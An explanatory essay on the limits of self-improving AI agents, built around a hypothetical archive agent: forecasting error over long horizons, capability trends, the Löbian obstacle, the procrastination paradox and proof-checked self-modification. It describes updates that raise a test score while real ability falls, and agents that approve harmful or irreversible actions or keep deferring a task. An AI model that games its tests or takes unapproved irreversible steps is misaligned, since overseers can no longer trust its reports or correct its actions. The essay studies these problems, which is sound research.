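*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a series of updates that all pass a correct test while the agent gets steadily worse. The test counts how many tasks an agent completes within a time limit. Suppose there are ten tasks. The first version completes all of them, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates the test score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the agent can do at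 all has fallen from 10 to 5. The agent loses one task per version, so the number of versions matters here, unlike in the countdown. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. It is an open question how fast the agent could decline if it adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

An agent can also damage its ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a learner that fits curves to data and may switch to more complicated curves whenever this raises its immediate utility. Each switch may look like an improvement on the data it already has. But if nothing limits the complexity, the range of possible curves can become so wide that no fixed amount of data is enough to choose among them reliably. The agent modifies itself only after proving that the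 change brings an immediate gain, but this proof does not show that it will still be able to learn reliably afterward.

Some experimental evidence suggests that harmful changes are common, though it doesn't test any of these theorems. *Gödel Agent* (2024) describes 100 trials in which an agent repeatedly rewrote itself to do better on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 of the trials, but only 14 ended with the agent worse than at the start. The agent could see its results and return to an earlier version, whereas the countdown agent and its operators do neither.

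Checking every version can also support a guarantee over many changes. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that rewrite their prompts, code and tools but not the underlying language model. An agent adopts a change only if tests on a sample of users' tasks show that its gains outweigh its possible losses by a definite margin. If the chances of a wrong decision add up to at most 5% over all the updates, the total improvement is at least the sum of those margins with 95% probability. This guarantee requires fresh evidence for every version, whereas Tětek and colleagues assume accuracy only once, at the start. It also does not ensure that improvement will continue. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a successful first update produces an agent that cannot generate another acceptable change.

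## How model error and unpredictable events shorten a useful plan

An agent that always chose the best plan by its own forecasts would still be limited by their accuracy, which usually falls further into the future. The archive agent's timetable for week 100 depends on damp in the storeroom, how well the agent will read by then, and registers that nobody has opened yet. Tětek and colleagues showed that self-modification does not increase the loss from a fixed error of belief. But that loss rises steeply with how far ahead the agent plans.

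### Three kinds of unknown

Some events happen by chance, with known odds. Suppose the archive agent knows that a pipe above the storeroom bursts in one week out of 200. More computation lets the agent prepare for more of the weeks in which the pipe might burst, but it doesn't change the odds of a burst.

The agent may also have the odds wrong, expecting one burst every 200 weeks when the true rate is one every 50. Observation can correct this. Computation helps only if the agent already has information it has not analysed, such as years of plumbing records. Otherwise, more computation can do harm. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how a planner that searches through a flawed model may pick plans that look good only because of the flaws. If the archive agent's model overstates how well one way of drying pages works, a thorough search is likely to find and recommend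 that method.

Finally, something may happen that the present version cannot describe. Suppose the first archive agent sorts every mark on a page into text, decoration or damage, but the clerks of one parish used marks in the margin as a code for adopted children. The agent's model cannot represent such a code, so the agent assigns it no probability, not even a low one. More computation with the same three categories won't help, but a later version with better categories might notice the code and decide that the catalogue needs another column.

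An agent can leave room for such surprises by adding a placeholder to its model. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, describe a learning agent that models only the situations it has met often and lumps all others into one extra state. It scores this state at zero when it wants to use what it knows, and as high as possible when it wants to explore. The archive agent could similarly allow a 1% chance each week that something outside its model will upset the plan. The plan would then have a 30% chance of lasting all 120 weeks undisturbed. But the agent has no good way to choose the 1%, and it still wouldn't know what to prepare for. Kearns and Singh's agent also has an easier task, because it knows how many states there are and the main proof assumes that its starting point makes no difference to its long-run results, so no early mistake is permanent.

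### Why the error grows with the square of the horizon

Kearns and Singh also proved the simulation lemma, which relates the accuracy of a model to the accuracy of the values an agent calculates with it. In its original form, it gives the accuracy the model needs. To predict the total reward of any policy over T steps to within ε, it is enough that every probability and every reward in the model is correct to within a constant multiple of

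(ε/(N·T·G))²

where N is the number of states and G is the largest total reward possible in T steps. A longer horizon raises T and, with discounting, usually G as well. The requirement is also expensive to meet. By the count that Kearns and Singh give, halving ε takes 16 times as many visits to each state.

Later authors usually turn the lemma around and ask how wrong a plan's value can be if the model has errors of a given size. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give for rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most

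ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the reward for one step, and ε_T is the largest total error in the probabilities of all possible next states. If the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong state, ε_T is 0.02, because that state gets 0.01 too much and another gets 0.01 too little.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is squared because of two separate effects. When the model predicts the wrong next state, it may also be wrong about everything that follows, which is worth up to 1/(1−γ). The model can make this mistake at every step, and discounting leaves the equivalent of 1/(1−γ) steps. An error in the reward affects only the step where it occurs, so the horizon multiplies it only once. For example, if the archive agent gives slightly too much credit for each finished page, its forecast is off by a little every week, but if it underestimates the risk of fire,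 it may be wrong about every week after the fire. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same contrast for plans with a fixed number of steps.

The next table assumes that the model gets every reward right but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step.

| Discount factor | Largest possible total reward | Error allowed by the usual lemma | Largest error possible |
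|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The usual lemma is clearly too pessimistic in the last row, where it allows an error ten times as large as the total reward. Lobel and Parr found the reason. The standard proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at each step forever, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. In fact, at least 99% of the probability that was in the right place stays there at each step, so at least 0.99ᵗ of it is still right after t steps. The last column uses their corrected formula,

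1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

They also give a two-state example in which the error is exactly this large. Doubling the last column gives the limits that Tětek and colleagues found for an agent that chooses its plan using wrong beliefs.

In the two-state example, model error acts like extra discounting. An agent with γ = 0.99 whose model misplaces 1% of the probability values its plan as if γ were about 0.98, so its effective horizon drops from 100 steps to 50. With γ = 0.999, the horizon drops from 1,000 to 91. An error of this size can keep the effective horizon below 100 steps no matter how close γ is to 1. The error in the plan's estimated value therefore grows with the square of the horizon only when the model error is small and the horizon is moderate. This growth levels off once most of the plan's value is already misestimated.

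### When a shorter horizon gives better results

An agent may do better by ignoring the distant parts of a plan if they are the least reliable, even though it cares about them. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the correct discount factor γ*, used to evaluate results, from the factor γ that the agent uses to compute its plan. The two should be equal if the agent has a perfect model and unlimited computation, but when the model is estimated from little data, a smaller γ can lead to better results as measured by γ*.

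Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A very flexible curve fitted to a few points will follow their random variation and predict new points badly. They show that a longer horizon makes planning more flexible in the same sense. They fix the rewards and count the policies that could be best under some set of transition probabilities. With γ = 0 and no ties, the only such policy takes the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, the number of such policies can only grow. In a problem with ten states and two actions, it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with a long horizon therefore has more policies to choose from, and when data are scarce, some of them will look excellent by luck.

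For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from planning with γ is, with probability at least 1−δ, no more than

(γ*−γ)/((1−γ*)(1−γ)) + (2/(1−γ)²)·√(ln(2SAP/δ)/(2n))

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, P the number of policies in the set just described, and n the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. The first term is the cost of looking less far ahead, and it disappears when γ reaches γ*. The second is the cost of having few data. It contains the square of the horizon again, and halving it takes four times as many data. Together they suggest that some intermediate γ is best and that this γ rises as data accumulate.

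The formula shows the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size. With γ* = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and 20 observations of each action in each of ten states, its 95% confidence bound on the loss is about 170 at best, even though no policy can lose more than 100.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and γ* = 0.99. For each problem, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trials of ten random actions. They estimated a model from each data set, computed the best policy for each of eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and measured how well each policy did in the true problem. The best γ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. This corresponds to an effective horizon of two or three steps, compared with 100 steps in the true problems.

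An agent could not have discovered this from its own forecasts. In a related test, policies looked steadily better in the estimated model as γ rose, but their results in the true problem improved at first and then got worse.

A lack of computation can have the same effect as a lack of data. In another experiment, the planner had an accurate simulator for a game with far too many states to search completely, so it sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. More computation therefore lengthened the useful plan, unlike in the case of the leaking pipe.

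The very short horizons are probably due in part to the random problems. Each action could lead to any of five of the ten states, so the effects of a choice would fade quickly and a short-sighted planner would lose little. The choice of a catalogue's format, by contrast, still matters after 100 weeks. The large losses that Tětek and colleagues found for impatient agents are worst cases for an otherwise perfect planner, so a planner with little data could still gain on average from a shorter horizon.

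Jiang and colleagues also tested a practical way to choose γ. They divided the data into three parts, planned with two, checked the plan against the third, and repeated this for each part. Over 10,000 random problems, the results were close to those of the best fixed γ at every data size. The archive agent could choose γ this way using data from its work so far, but it has no data from after a rewrite it has never made.

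Later work mostly supports the effect and adds conditions:

- *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) again finds that intermediate values of γ work best and that the best value rises as the model improves.
- *POMRL* (2022) finds that accurate prior knowledge lengthens the best horizon, much as extra data would. A new version that inherits good records from its predecessors could therefore plan further ahead than one that starts from nothing.
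- Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty against overfitting. How much this helps depends strongly on the data.
- Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, consider agents that cannot see the whole situation. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart. With exact sensors, the longest horizon did best. With some noise, a shorter one could do better, and with a lot of noise no horizon helped.

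*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for simulating further ahead. Its agents learn from fixed records and routinely simulate 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 data sets, the method was competitive with the leading cautious methods, and it achieved the best results yet on seven. Versions with short simulations failed badly. An agent that stops simulating after five steps must still estimate the value of everything afterwards, and agents trained on fixed records tend to overrate situations they have never seen. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but less than 0.01 after 500.

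These long simulations work because they stop wherever the model becomes unreliable. Ni and colleagues train several models on the same records and end a simulated run when the models disagree too much. How far ahead the agent can plan then depends on what it is predicting. The archive agent might forecast routine transcription a year ahead but stop its forecast at the first unopened crate, or at a rewrite of itself unlike any it has made.

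### Errors that multiply

Errors add up in the simulation lemma, but they can also compound when a model uses each prediction as the input to the next. For such a model, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an approximate limit of εLᴴ/(L−1) on the error after H steps, where each step introduces an error of at most ε and multiplies existing errors by a factor L greater than 1.

Now let the steps be versions. Suppose the archive agent's forecast of what its successor will do is off by 1%, and the error doubles with each further version. If the plan can tolerate an error of 32%, it holds for five versions. In general, the number of versions is

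n = log(tolerable error/initial error)/log(growth factor)

| Initial error | Growth per version | Versions until the error reaches 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | ×2 | 5 |
| 0.1% | ×2 | 8.3 |
| 1% | ×1.5 | 8.5 |
| 1% | ×1.1 | 36 |

Making the first forecast ten times more accurate extends the useful plan by only about 3.3 versions. Reducing the error's growth factor from 2 to 1.5 extends it slightly more. If the error instead rose by one percentage point per version, the plan would hold for 31 versions.

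In simulated worlds, a learned model that predicts the first few steps accurately can still be poor at predicting or planning further ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) compares a new model with an older one, TD-MPC2, on a task with a simulated finger. After three steps, the new model's error was 0.72 and TD-MPC2's was 3.48, but after 20 steps the new model's error was 11.55 and TD-MPC2's was 3.90. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three models on a navigation task, and the one that best predicted the next step was the worst at planning towards distant goals. With only three models, another difference between them, such as how much of the past each one uses, could explain that result.

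However, errors do not always grow exponentially. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found exponential growth in one model but much slower growth in three others. In the finger task, the new model's error grew quickly but more slowly than an exponential. All these experiments measure error over time steps in a fixed world, so they don't show that errors double from one version of an agent to the next. The doubling in the table is an assumption, and an agent would need to measure its own rate.

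Discounting can hide this kind of growth. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a limit on the error in a plan's value that holds only if the discount factor γ times the growth factor is less than 1. Errors can therefore grow by up to about 11% a step when γ = 0.9, but by only about 1% when γ = 0.99, which gives the future more weight.

### The agent's own ability as an unknown

The archive agent plans to leave the water-damaged registers to its fifth version, so it also has to forecast its own future ability, which may be the hardest variable to predict.

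The best-known measurements of growth in AI ability come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This measures the model's ability, not how far ahead it can plan. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives three doubling times for the time horizon, depending on which years are included in the fit.

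| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in 20 weeks | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | ×1.6 | ×3.6 | ×13 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | ×2.1 | ×6.9 | ×48 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | ×3.0 | ×17 | ×300 |

The lowest and highest forecasts differ by a factor of less than two at the first rewrite and by a factor of 23 after two years. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Two more years of growth would take this to about 70 hours of human work at the slowest rate and about 1,600 at the fastest. An agent deciding whether to put off a 400-hour job until then would wait under the highest forecast but not under the lowest.

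The growth rate would be uncertain even if the right years were chosen. For the trend since 2023, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which implies growth of 23 to 113 times in two years. Changing the set of test tasks raised the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that of a version of GPT-4 by 57%. The rate also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months in software and reasoning, but about 20 months in self-driving, or growth of 2.3 times in two years.

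These figures also predate METR's March 2026 correction. More importantly for a self-modifying agent, the series compares models from many developers, not successive versions of one agent. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) treat the trend as a measurement rather than a law because researchers disagree about whether tasks are comparable across model generations and whether the results carry over to real work.

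An agent could reduce some of this uncertainty by recording how much it improves with each rewrite. But a later version may use methods that the present one cannot describe, and the present version will not discover those methods by computing for longer.

### What replanning can and cannot repair

For many decisions, the agent doesn't need long forecasts. It can plan a few weeks ahead, see what happens and plan again. Each new observation replaces a forecast, so errors have less time to build up. If the fifth version turns out to be a poor reader, some earlier version will probably notice the slow progress and change the timetable.

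A planner that keeps replanning can still start in the wrong direction if it looks too few steps ahead. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on 16 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Their planner looked five steps ahead, acted, observed the result and planned again. Even with a perfect simulator in place of a learned model, its success rate fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away. The planner judged each option by how close it brought the arm and objects to the target, which does not work when the arm must first make a detour. Replanning could not fix this because the simulator's forecasts were already correct.

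With a learned model and distant goals, replanning raised success only from 23% to 30%. Letting the planner look as far as the goal raised success to 47%, and giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%. Alrasheed and colleagues point out that a score measuring real progress might also solve the problem. The archive agent would face a similar problem if it judged each week by the number of pages finished. It might never stop to design a good format, however often it replanned, because the benefit would come much later.

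Replanning also doesn't help with commitments the agent cannot reverse. If it cuts book bindings to scan pages faster, or discards originals after transcribing them, no later version can reverse that choice. The same applies to a rewrite that changes the agent's goal or how it makes decisions, unless someone outside can restore the old version, because the next version will replan with the new goal or procedure.

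Waiting can also do irreversible damage. If mould is spreading through the water-damaged registers, the agent may discover in week 60 that its reading has improved more slowly than expected, and by then some pages will be lost. Photographing every page in week 1 would delay other work, but the agent could then postpone the transcription without knowing how well its fifth version will read.

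## What can be proved about a successor whose choices cannot be predicted

At week 20, the archive agent has to decide whether to install a successor that can read ink it cannot read itself. It can't check the successor's readings in advance, because an agent that could work them all out would not need the successor. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies this to any agent that builds a more capable one. If the parent could check what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be smarter in any way. *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) called this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves.

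The agent therefore has to judge its successor's aims and methods without knowing its choices. This is called Vingean reflection. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know its moves or Kasparov's replies in advance, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win and would go about it effectively.

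The principle concerns what a parent can predict in practice. Deep Blue's programmers had the program, so given enough centuries they could have worked out any one of its moves with pencil and paper, but they couldn't have done this for every position in the time a game allows.

The perfect planner of Everitt and colleagues never faces the problem of an unpredictable successor, because it foresees exactly what each policy will do. *New report*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper on the subject, treats this assumption of perfect foresight as a general failing of expected utility maximization as a model of self-improving agents. The problem can arise even when an agent doesn't rewrite itself. Yudkowsky points out that a chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what those thoughts will be, but relies on them to aim at winning.

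The formal work represents Vingean reflection by having the agent try to prove only statements that cover all its successor's actions. The archive agent might prove that its successor will never publish an entry without keeping a photograph of the page, but it would not try to prove that the successor will read a certain smudge as "Thomas".

### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an agent that has a goal and a formal theory T, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving other statements from them. T could be Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) or ZFC (the usual axioms for set theory). The agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, meaning that it will lead either to the goal or to nothing of importance.

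Building a successor is an action too, so it also needs a proof. Suppose the successor will follow the same rule and use the same theory. The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor's program lets it take an action only after it has found a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. If the successor takes no action, nothing of importance happens.
3. So for every action the successor takes, T proves that the action is safe.
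4. Whatever T proves is true.
5. So every action the successor takes is safe, and building the successor is safe.

The agent can make this argument without predicting any particular action. It can establish step 1 by inspecting the successor's program. But step 4 is a claim about T itself, and the agent has to prove it in T.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, find the same gap in an agent that may weigh probabilities. This agent has a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. A clever component that the agent does not fully trust suggests alternatives, each with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A simple checker examines the proof, and the agent takes the default action if the proof is missing or faulty. If T proves only true statements, the suggestions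 therefore cannot lower the agent's expected utility.

Suppose the archive agent wants to install a successor of the same design. It must prove that the action installs that successor, and that the successor's default actions will do at least as well as its own. Both are facts about the particular rewrite, and the agent may well be able to prove them. It must also prove that the successor's actual choices will do at least as well as those defaults, which again requires the step "whatever my successor proves is true".

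### Why the agent cannot take this step

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, applies to any theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If such a theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can already prove φ. The agent therefore cannot assume in general that T's proofs are reliable and wait to see what T proves, because once it makes that assumption about a statement, it can prove the statement.

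To see why, let φ be "burning the registers is safe", and suppose that T contains the rule "if T proves φ, then φ". Logicians can construct sentences that refer to themselves, so let L be the sentence "If T proves L, then burning the registers is safe."

1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T can also prove that it proves L, because checking a given proof is a routine calculation. Together with L, this yields φ. So if T proves L, it also proves φ.
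2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. Combined with the rule "if T proves φ, then φ", this gives "if T proves L, then φ".
4. That statement is L, so T has now proved L.
5. By step 1, T also proves φ, and the agent may burn the registers.

The same reasoning works for any φ, including "0 = 1", so an agent that adopted the rule for every statement could prove anything. The agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe could prove that every action is at least as good as its default, so its checker could approve any action.

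Without the rule, T remains consistent, but the agent cannot justify installing a successor that uses T, even an exact copy of itself. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also affects Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine, according to Fallenstein and Soares.

The designers may be completely confident that T is sound, and they may be right. They can use this confidence when they build the first agent because their own reasoning isn't confined to T, but the agent cannot repeat their argument when it builds the second.

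Loosening the agent's rule does not help. Suppose the agent may take an action if the action is safe, or if the agent can prove that the action passes this same test. Under this rule, an action passes if T proves that it passes, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every action passes, and the agent never has to prove that any of them is safe.

### How many successors a proof can cover

An agent can take the forbidden step for a theory weaker than its own. Let T+1 be T plus axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. Let T+2 be T+1 plus the same kind of axioms about T+1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T+1 can then approve a successor that reasons in T.

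An agent at T+5 can approve a successor at T+4, which can approve one at T+3, and so on until the fifth successor, which reasons in plain T and cannot approve a successor. The first agent does not have to examine the whole chain, because it accepts whatever its successor proves in T+4, including that the next successor is safe. Fallenstein and Soares start their example at T+7 and get seven rewrites.

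Five successors are exactly enough for the archive agent, which will rewrite itself five times in 120 weeks. If it rewrote itself every two weeks, it would need to start at T+59. It might need T+119 if it also had to prove each week that it could safely leave itself running for another week. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the program unchanged as a special case of rewriting it, in which the new agent is identical to the old one. The agent can therefore exhaust the chain without ever changing its program.

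Designers could start at T+1,000,000, since writing a larger number takes almost no effort. For a project with an end date, the obstacle is then much less of a problem than forecasting errors that double with every version, which no choice of theory can prevent. But an agent meant to run indefinitely would eventually reach a version that could not approve any successor of the same kind, however obviously good. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution satisfactory.

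Each successor also reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, so it cannot prove some theorems that its parent can. A standard example comes from the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever order he cuts them in. Peano arithmetic can prove this for each particular height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. If T is Peano arithmetic, T+1 can prove the general statement, because it can show that T has a proof for every height and that these proofs are reliable. The archive agent is unlikely to need this theorem.

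Starting at an infinite level doesn't remove the limit. Ordinals extend the counting numbers, with ω coming after all the finite ones, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The theory T+ω contains the axioms of T+n for every finite n. An agent that uses T+ω can approve a successor at any finite level, but it must choose a particular one.

| Theory of the first version | Theory its successor can use | Longest possible chain of successors |
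|---|---|---|
| T | None that it can approve | 0 |
| T+5 | T+4 or lower | 5 |
| T+ω | T+n, for any finite n | Finite, with the length set at the first rewrite |
| T+ω·2 | T+ω+n, for any finite n | Finite, with a length set at the first rewrite and a further length set on leaving T+ω |

Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so no starting level gives an endless chain. A higher level only lets the agent delay choosing how many rewrites to allow. This could still be useful, because the archive agent could wait until week 20, when it knows more about how often it will need them.

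### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in successors is also dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

Suppose the archive agent has a similar job. It must send photographs of the registers to a second archive, but the week doesn't matter. It reasons that next week's version will either send them or have proved that they will be sent later. Since the photographs will be sent either way, it concludes that it can safely wait. Every later version reasons in the same way, so the photographs are never sent.

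This argument works only if each version assumes that the next one's proofs are reliable. Every version then relies on a later one, and no version does the job. A deadline in week 120 would remove the paradox, because the last version would have no successor to leave the job to. If the project had no end, the chain of reasoning would have no starting point.

An agent that reasons in ZFC avoids the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. It can't prove that leaving the job to its successor is as good as doing it now, so if its default is to do the job, it does so. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox, and they warn that a way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

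The paradox also requires the agent to be completely indifferent to delay. If it discounts the future, or thinks there is any chance that the next version will fail, it will prefer to send the photographs now. But a slight preference may not be enough for an ε-optimizer. If the job is worth 1 and γ = 0.99, a week's delay reduces that value by 0.01. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 could still put the job off every week, as long as it mistakenly expected the next version to do it.

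### Longer chains and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the chain of successors without giving each one a weaker theory than the last. Both avoid the contradiction from Löb's theorem, but neither gives the agent very sensible beliefs.

**Infinitely descending theories.** Suppose that each theory in an endless list, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, contains axioms stating that whatever the next theory proves is true. An agent using any of these theories could then approve a successor that uses the next one.

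The simplest version of this fails. The theories differ only in their indices, so T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. Since T₀ accepts the proofs of T₁, it also accepts its own, and so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff added a condition. Logicians can represent every proof by a number. Theory Tₙ now accepts the proofs of Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not represent a proof of a contradiction in some much stronger theory, such as the set theory ZF. If ZF is consistent, an agent can check the condition for any particular n by calculation. But it can't prove the condition for every n, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent, which its own theory is too weak to do. It therefore can't raise all the indices at once, which removes the contradiction.

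The agent can still prove that if the condition held for every n, its own theory would be inconsistent. It concludes that the condition fails for some n, which means it believes that ZF contains a contradiction and that its line of trusted successors will end, though it can't say where. If ZF is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, the line never ends. An archive agent with this belief might refuse to leave any work to distant versions, even though it could approve each successor when the time came.

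A cleverer condition would not remove the problem entirely. In any endless sequence of theories where each accepts all the next one's proofs, every theory must be wrong about some property of the whole numbers. The procrastination paradox suggests why, since agents using such theories could each prove that a later version would eventually press a button, even if none ever did.

In parametric polymorphism, every version of the agent uses the same theory, which includes a symbol κ for some whole number that the agent does not know. If κ is greater than zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude that the statement is true with κ−1 in place of κ.

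For example, suppose the archive agent's successor will act only after proving that no register will be destroyed for κ weeks. The parent can conclude only that the registers will be safe for κ−1 weeks after the successor takes over. But the successor takes over a week from now, so if the parent can also prove that the registers will be safe during that first week, they are safe for κ weeks from now. The parent has then proved the same guarantee for its own action that the successor must prove, and the pattern can repeat without shortening the guarantee.

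The theory is consistent because the new axioms have no effect when κ = 0, and if the axioms are true when κ is n, they are also true when κ is n+1. So κ can be 120 or a million, and people outside the system can conclude that the agent's plan is safe for any finite number of weeks, but the agent cannot. It can't even prove that κ is greater than zero, so it never knows whether its proof covers the whole project. It is also unclear what κ would represent to a real agent, or what it would mean to believe the theory.

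### Trusting successors about fewer things

Fallenstein later produced an endless sequence of theories that prove only true statements. As a tradeoff, each theory accepts the next one's proofs only for statements whose falsehood a finite calculation could reveal. Fallenstein and Soares give the example that, for every time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world up to time *t*. In a computable world, if this claim were false, it would fail at some definite time.

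The archive agent could therefore accept its successor's proof that no register will ever be lost. It could not accept a proof that the photographs will go eventually, because no finite wait could disprove it. This restriction blocks the reasoning behind the procrastination paradox.

It still allows an agent to compare the values of plans if the agent discounts the future. Fallenstein and Soares show that one plan is worth at least as much as another exactly when

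u₀ + γu₁ + … + γᵐuₘ + Rₘ ≥ v₀ + γv₁ + … + γᵏvₖ

for all m and k. Here u and v are the expected utilities of the suggested and default plans at each step, and Rₘ is the most that all steps after m could add. (Their proof allows other discounting rules too, provided that the total weight of the future is finite and the agent can calculate the quantities involved.)

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the default plan earns 0.5 every week, for a discounted total of 5. A successor that did nothing for seven weeks could earn at most 4.8 afterwards, so those seven weeks would be enough to disprove a claim that permanent idleness was as good as the default. Without discounting, there might always be enough time left to make up for the lost weeks.

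Discounting allows an endless line of agents to accept one another's proofs about value, but it also lets an ε-optimizer accept large losses in the distant future. The guarantee covers only the agent's discounted value.

### Agents that do not work by proof

A natural objection is that the Löbian obstacle comes from an unrealistic model and has little to do with real agents, since people and most machines act without proofs. MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. It defends the work by arguing that proof seemed to be the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

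Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but consider it a natural one for reasoning about a successor's program. They expect a self-improving agent to use some form of formal logic when it needs very high confidence. Soares and Fallenstein note in their research agenda that engineers already use formal methods for software such as autopilots.

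This reply is more convincing for some successors than for others. The research agenda contrasts a military drone with an artificial general. Current methods might verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general has to run an entire war and can invent strategies that nobody expected. Similarly, if the archive agent uses a large neural network to read, its program may contain no simple rule that shows when it will read a page correctly. The proof would then fail at step 1, before the Löbian obstacle became relevant. Proof is more promising for the ordinary code around the network, such as the code that decides which files the agent may delete.

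Fallenstein and Soares also reply that the procrastination paradox does not depend on the details of formal logic, because an agent can fall into it whenever it trusts its successor's reasoning enough. They cite a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but still allows almost the same paradox. This is the stronger reply, because it does not require real agents to resemble the ones in the model. However, it shows the problem in only one alternative system, and other kinds of uncertain reasoning may avoid it.

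### Changes that carry their own proofs

The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent tries to approve in advance everything its successors might prove. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that self-modifying programs should instead check each proof as it arrives, which does not require approval in advance.

The proposal has three parts. The substrate is the system that may change. A proposer, which may be a person, a language model or a search program, suggests a change and supplies evidence that it is acceptable. A gate checks the evidence and rejects the change if the evidence is inadequate. Nobody has to trust the proposer, so the arrangement resembles the suggester and checker that Fallenstein and Soares describe.

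Amin builds on a reflective tower, a stack of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each interpreter runs the one below it, and a program can change how the interpreter running it works. Programmers have built such towers since the 1980s but have found them very hard to reason about. Amin cites a result by Wand that, in one system of this general kind, a programmer with full access to the level above could safely substitute one program for another only if the two were identical apart from the names of their variables.

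Amin thinks the idea is worth revisiting because proof checkers have become practical for large programs and language models can now suggest changes together with proofs. In the example, the gate uses the proof checker Lean. The gate accepts only conservative extensions, which may add new behaviour but must preserve what already worked.

The gate accepts a change that lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6 and no valid proof could exist.

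These guarantees hold over any number of versions. If every change preserves what worked before it, the hundredth version still preserves what worked in the first. Amin's system can keep changing without moving to weaker theories because it does not have to prove that the Lean checker is sound. People trust the checker from outside, much as the designers of the proof-based agent trust T.

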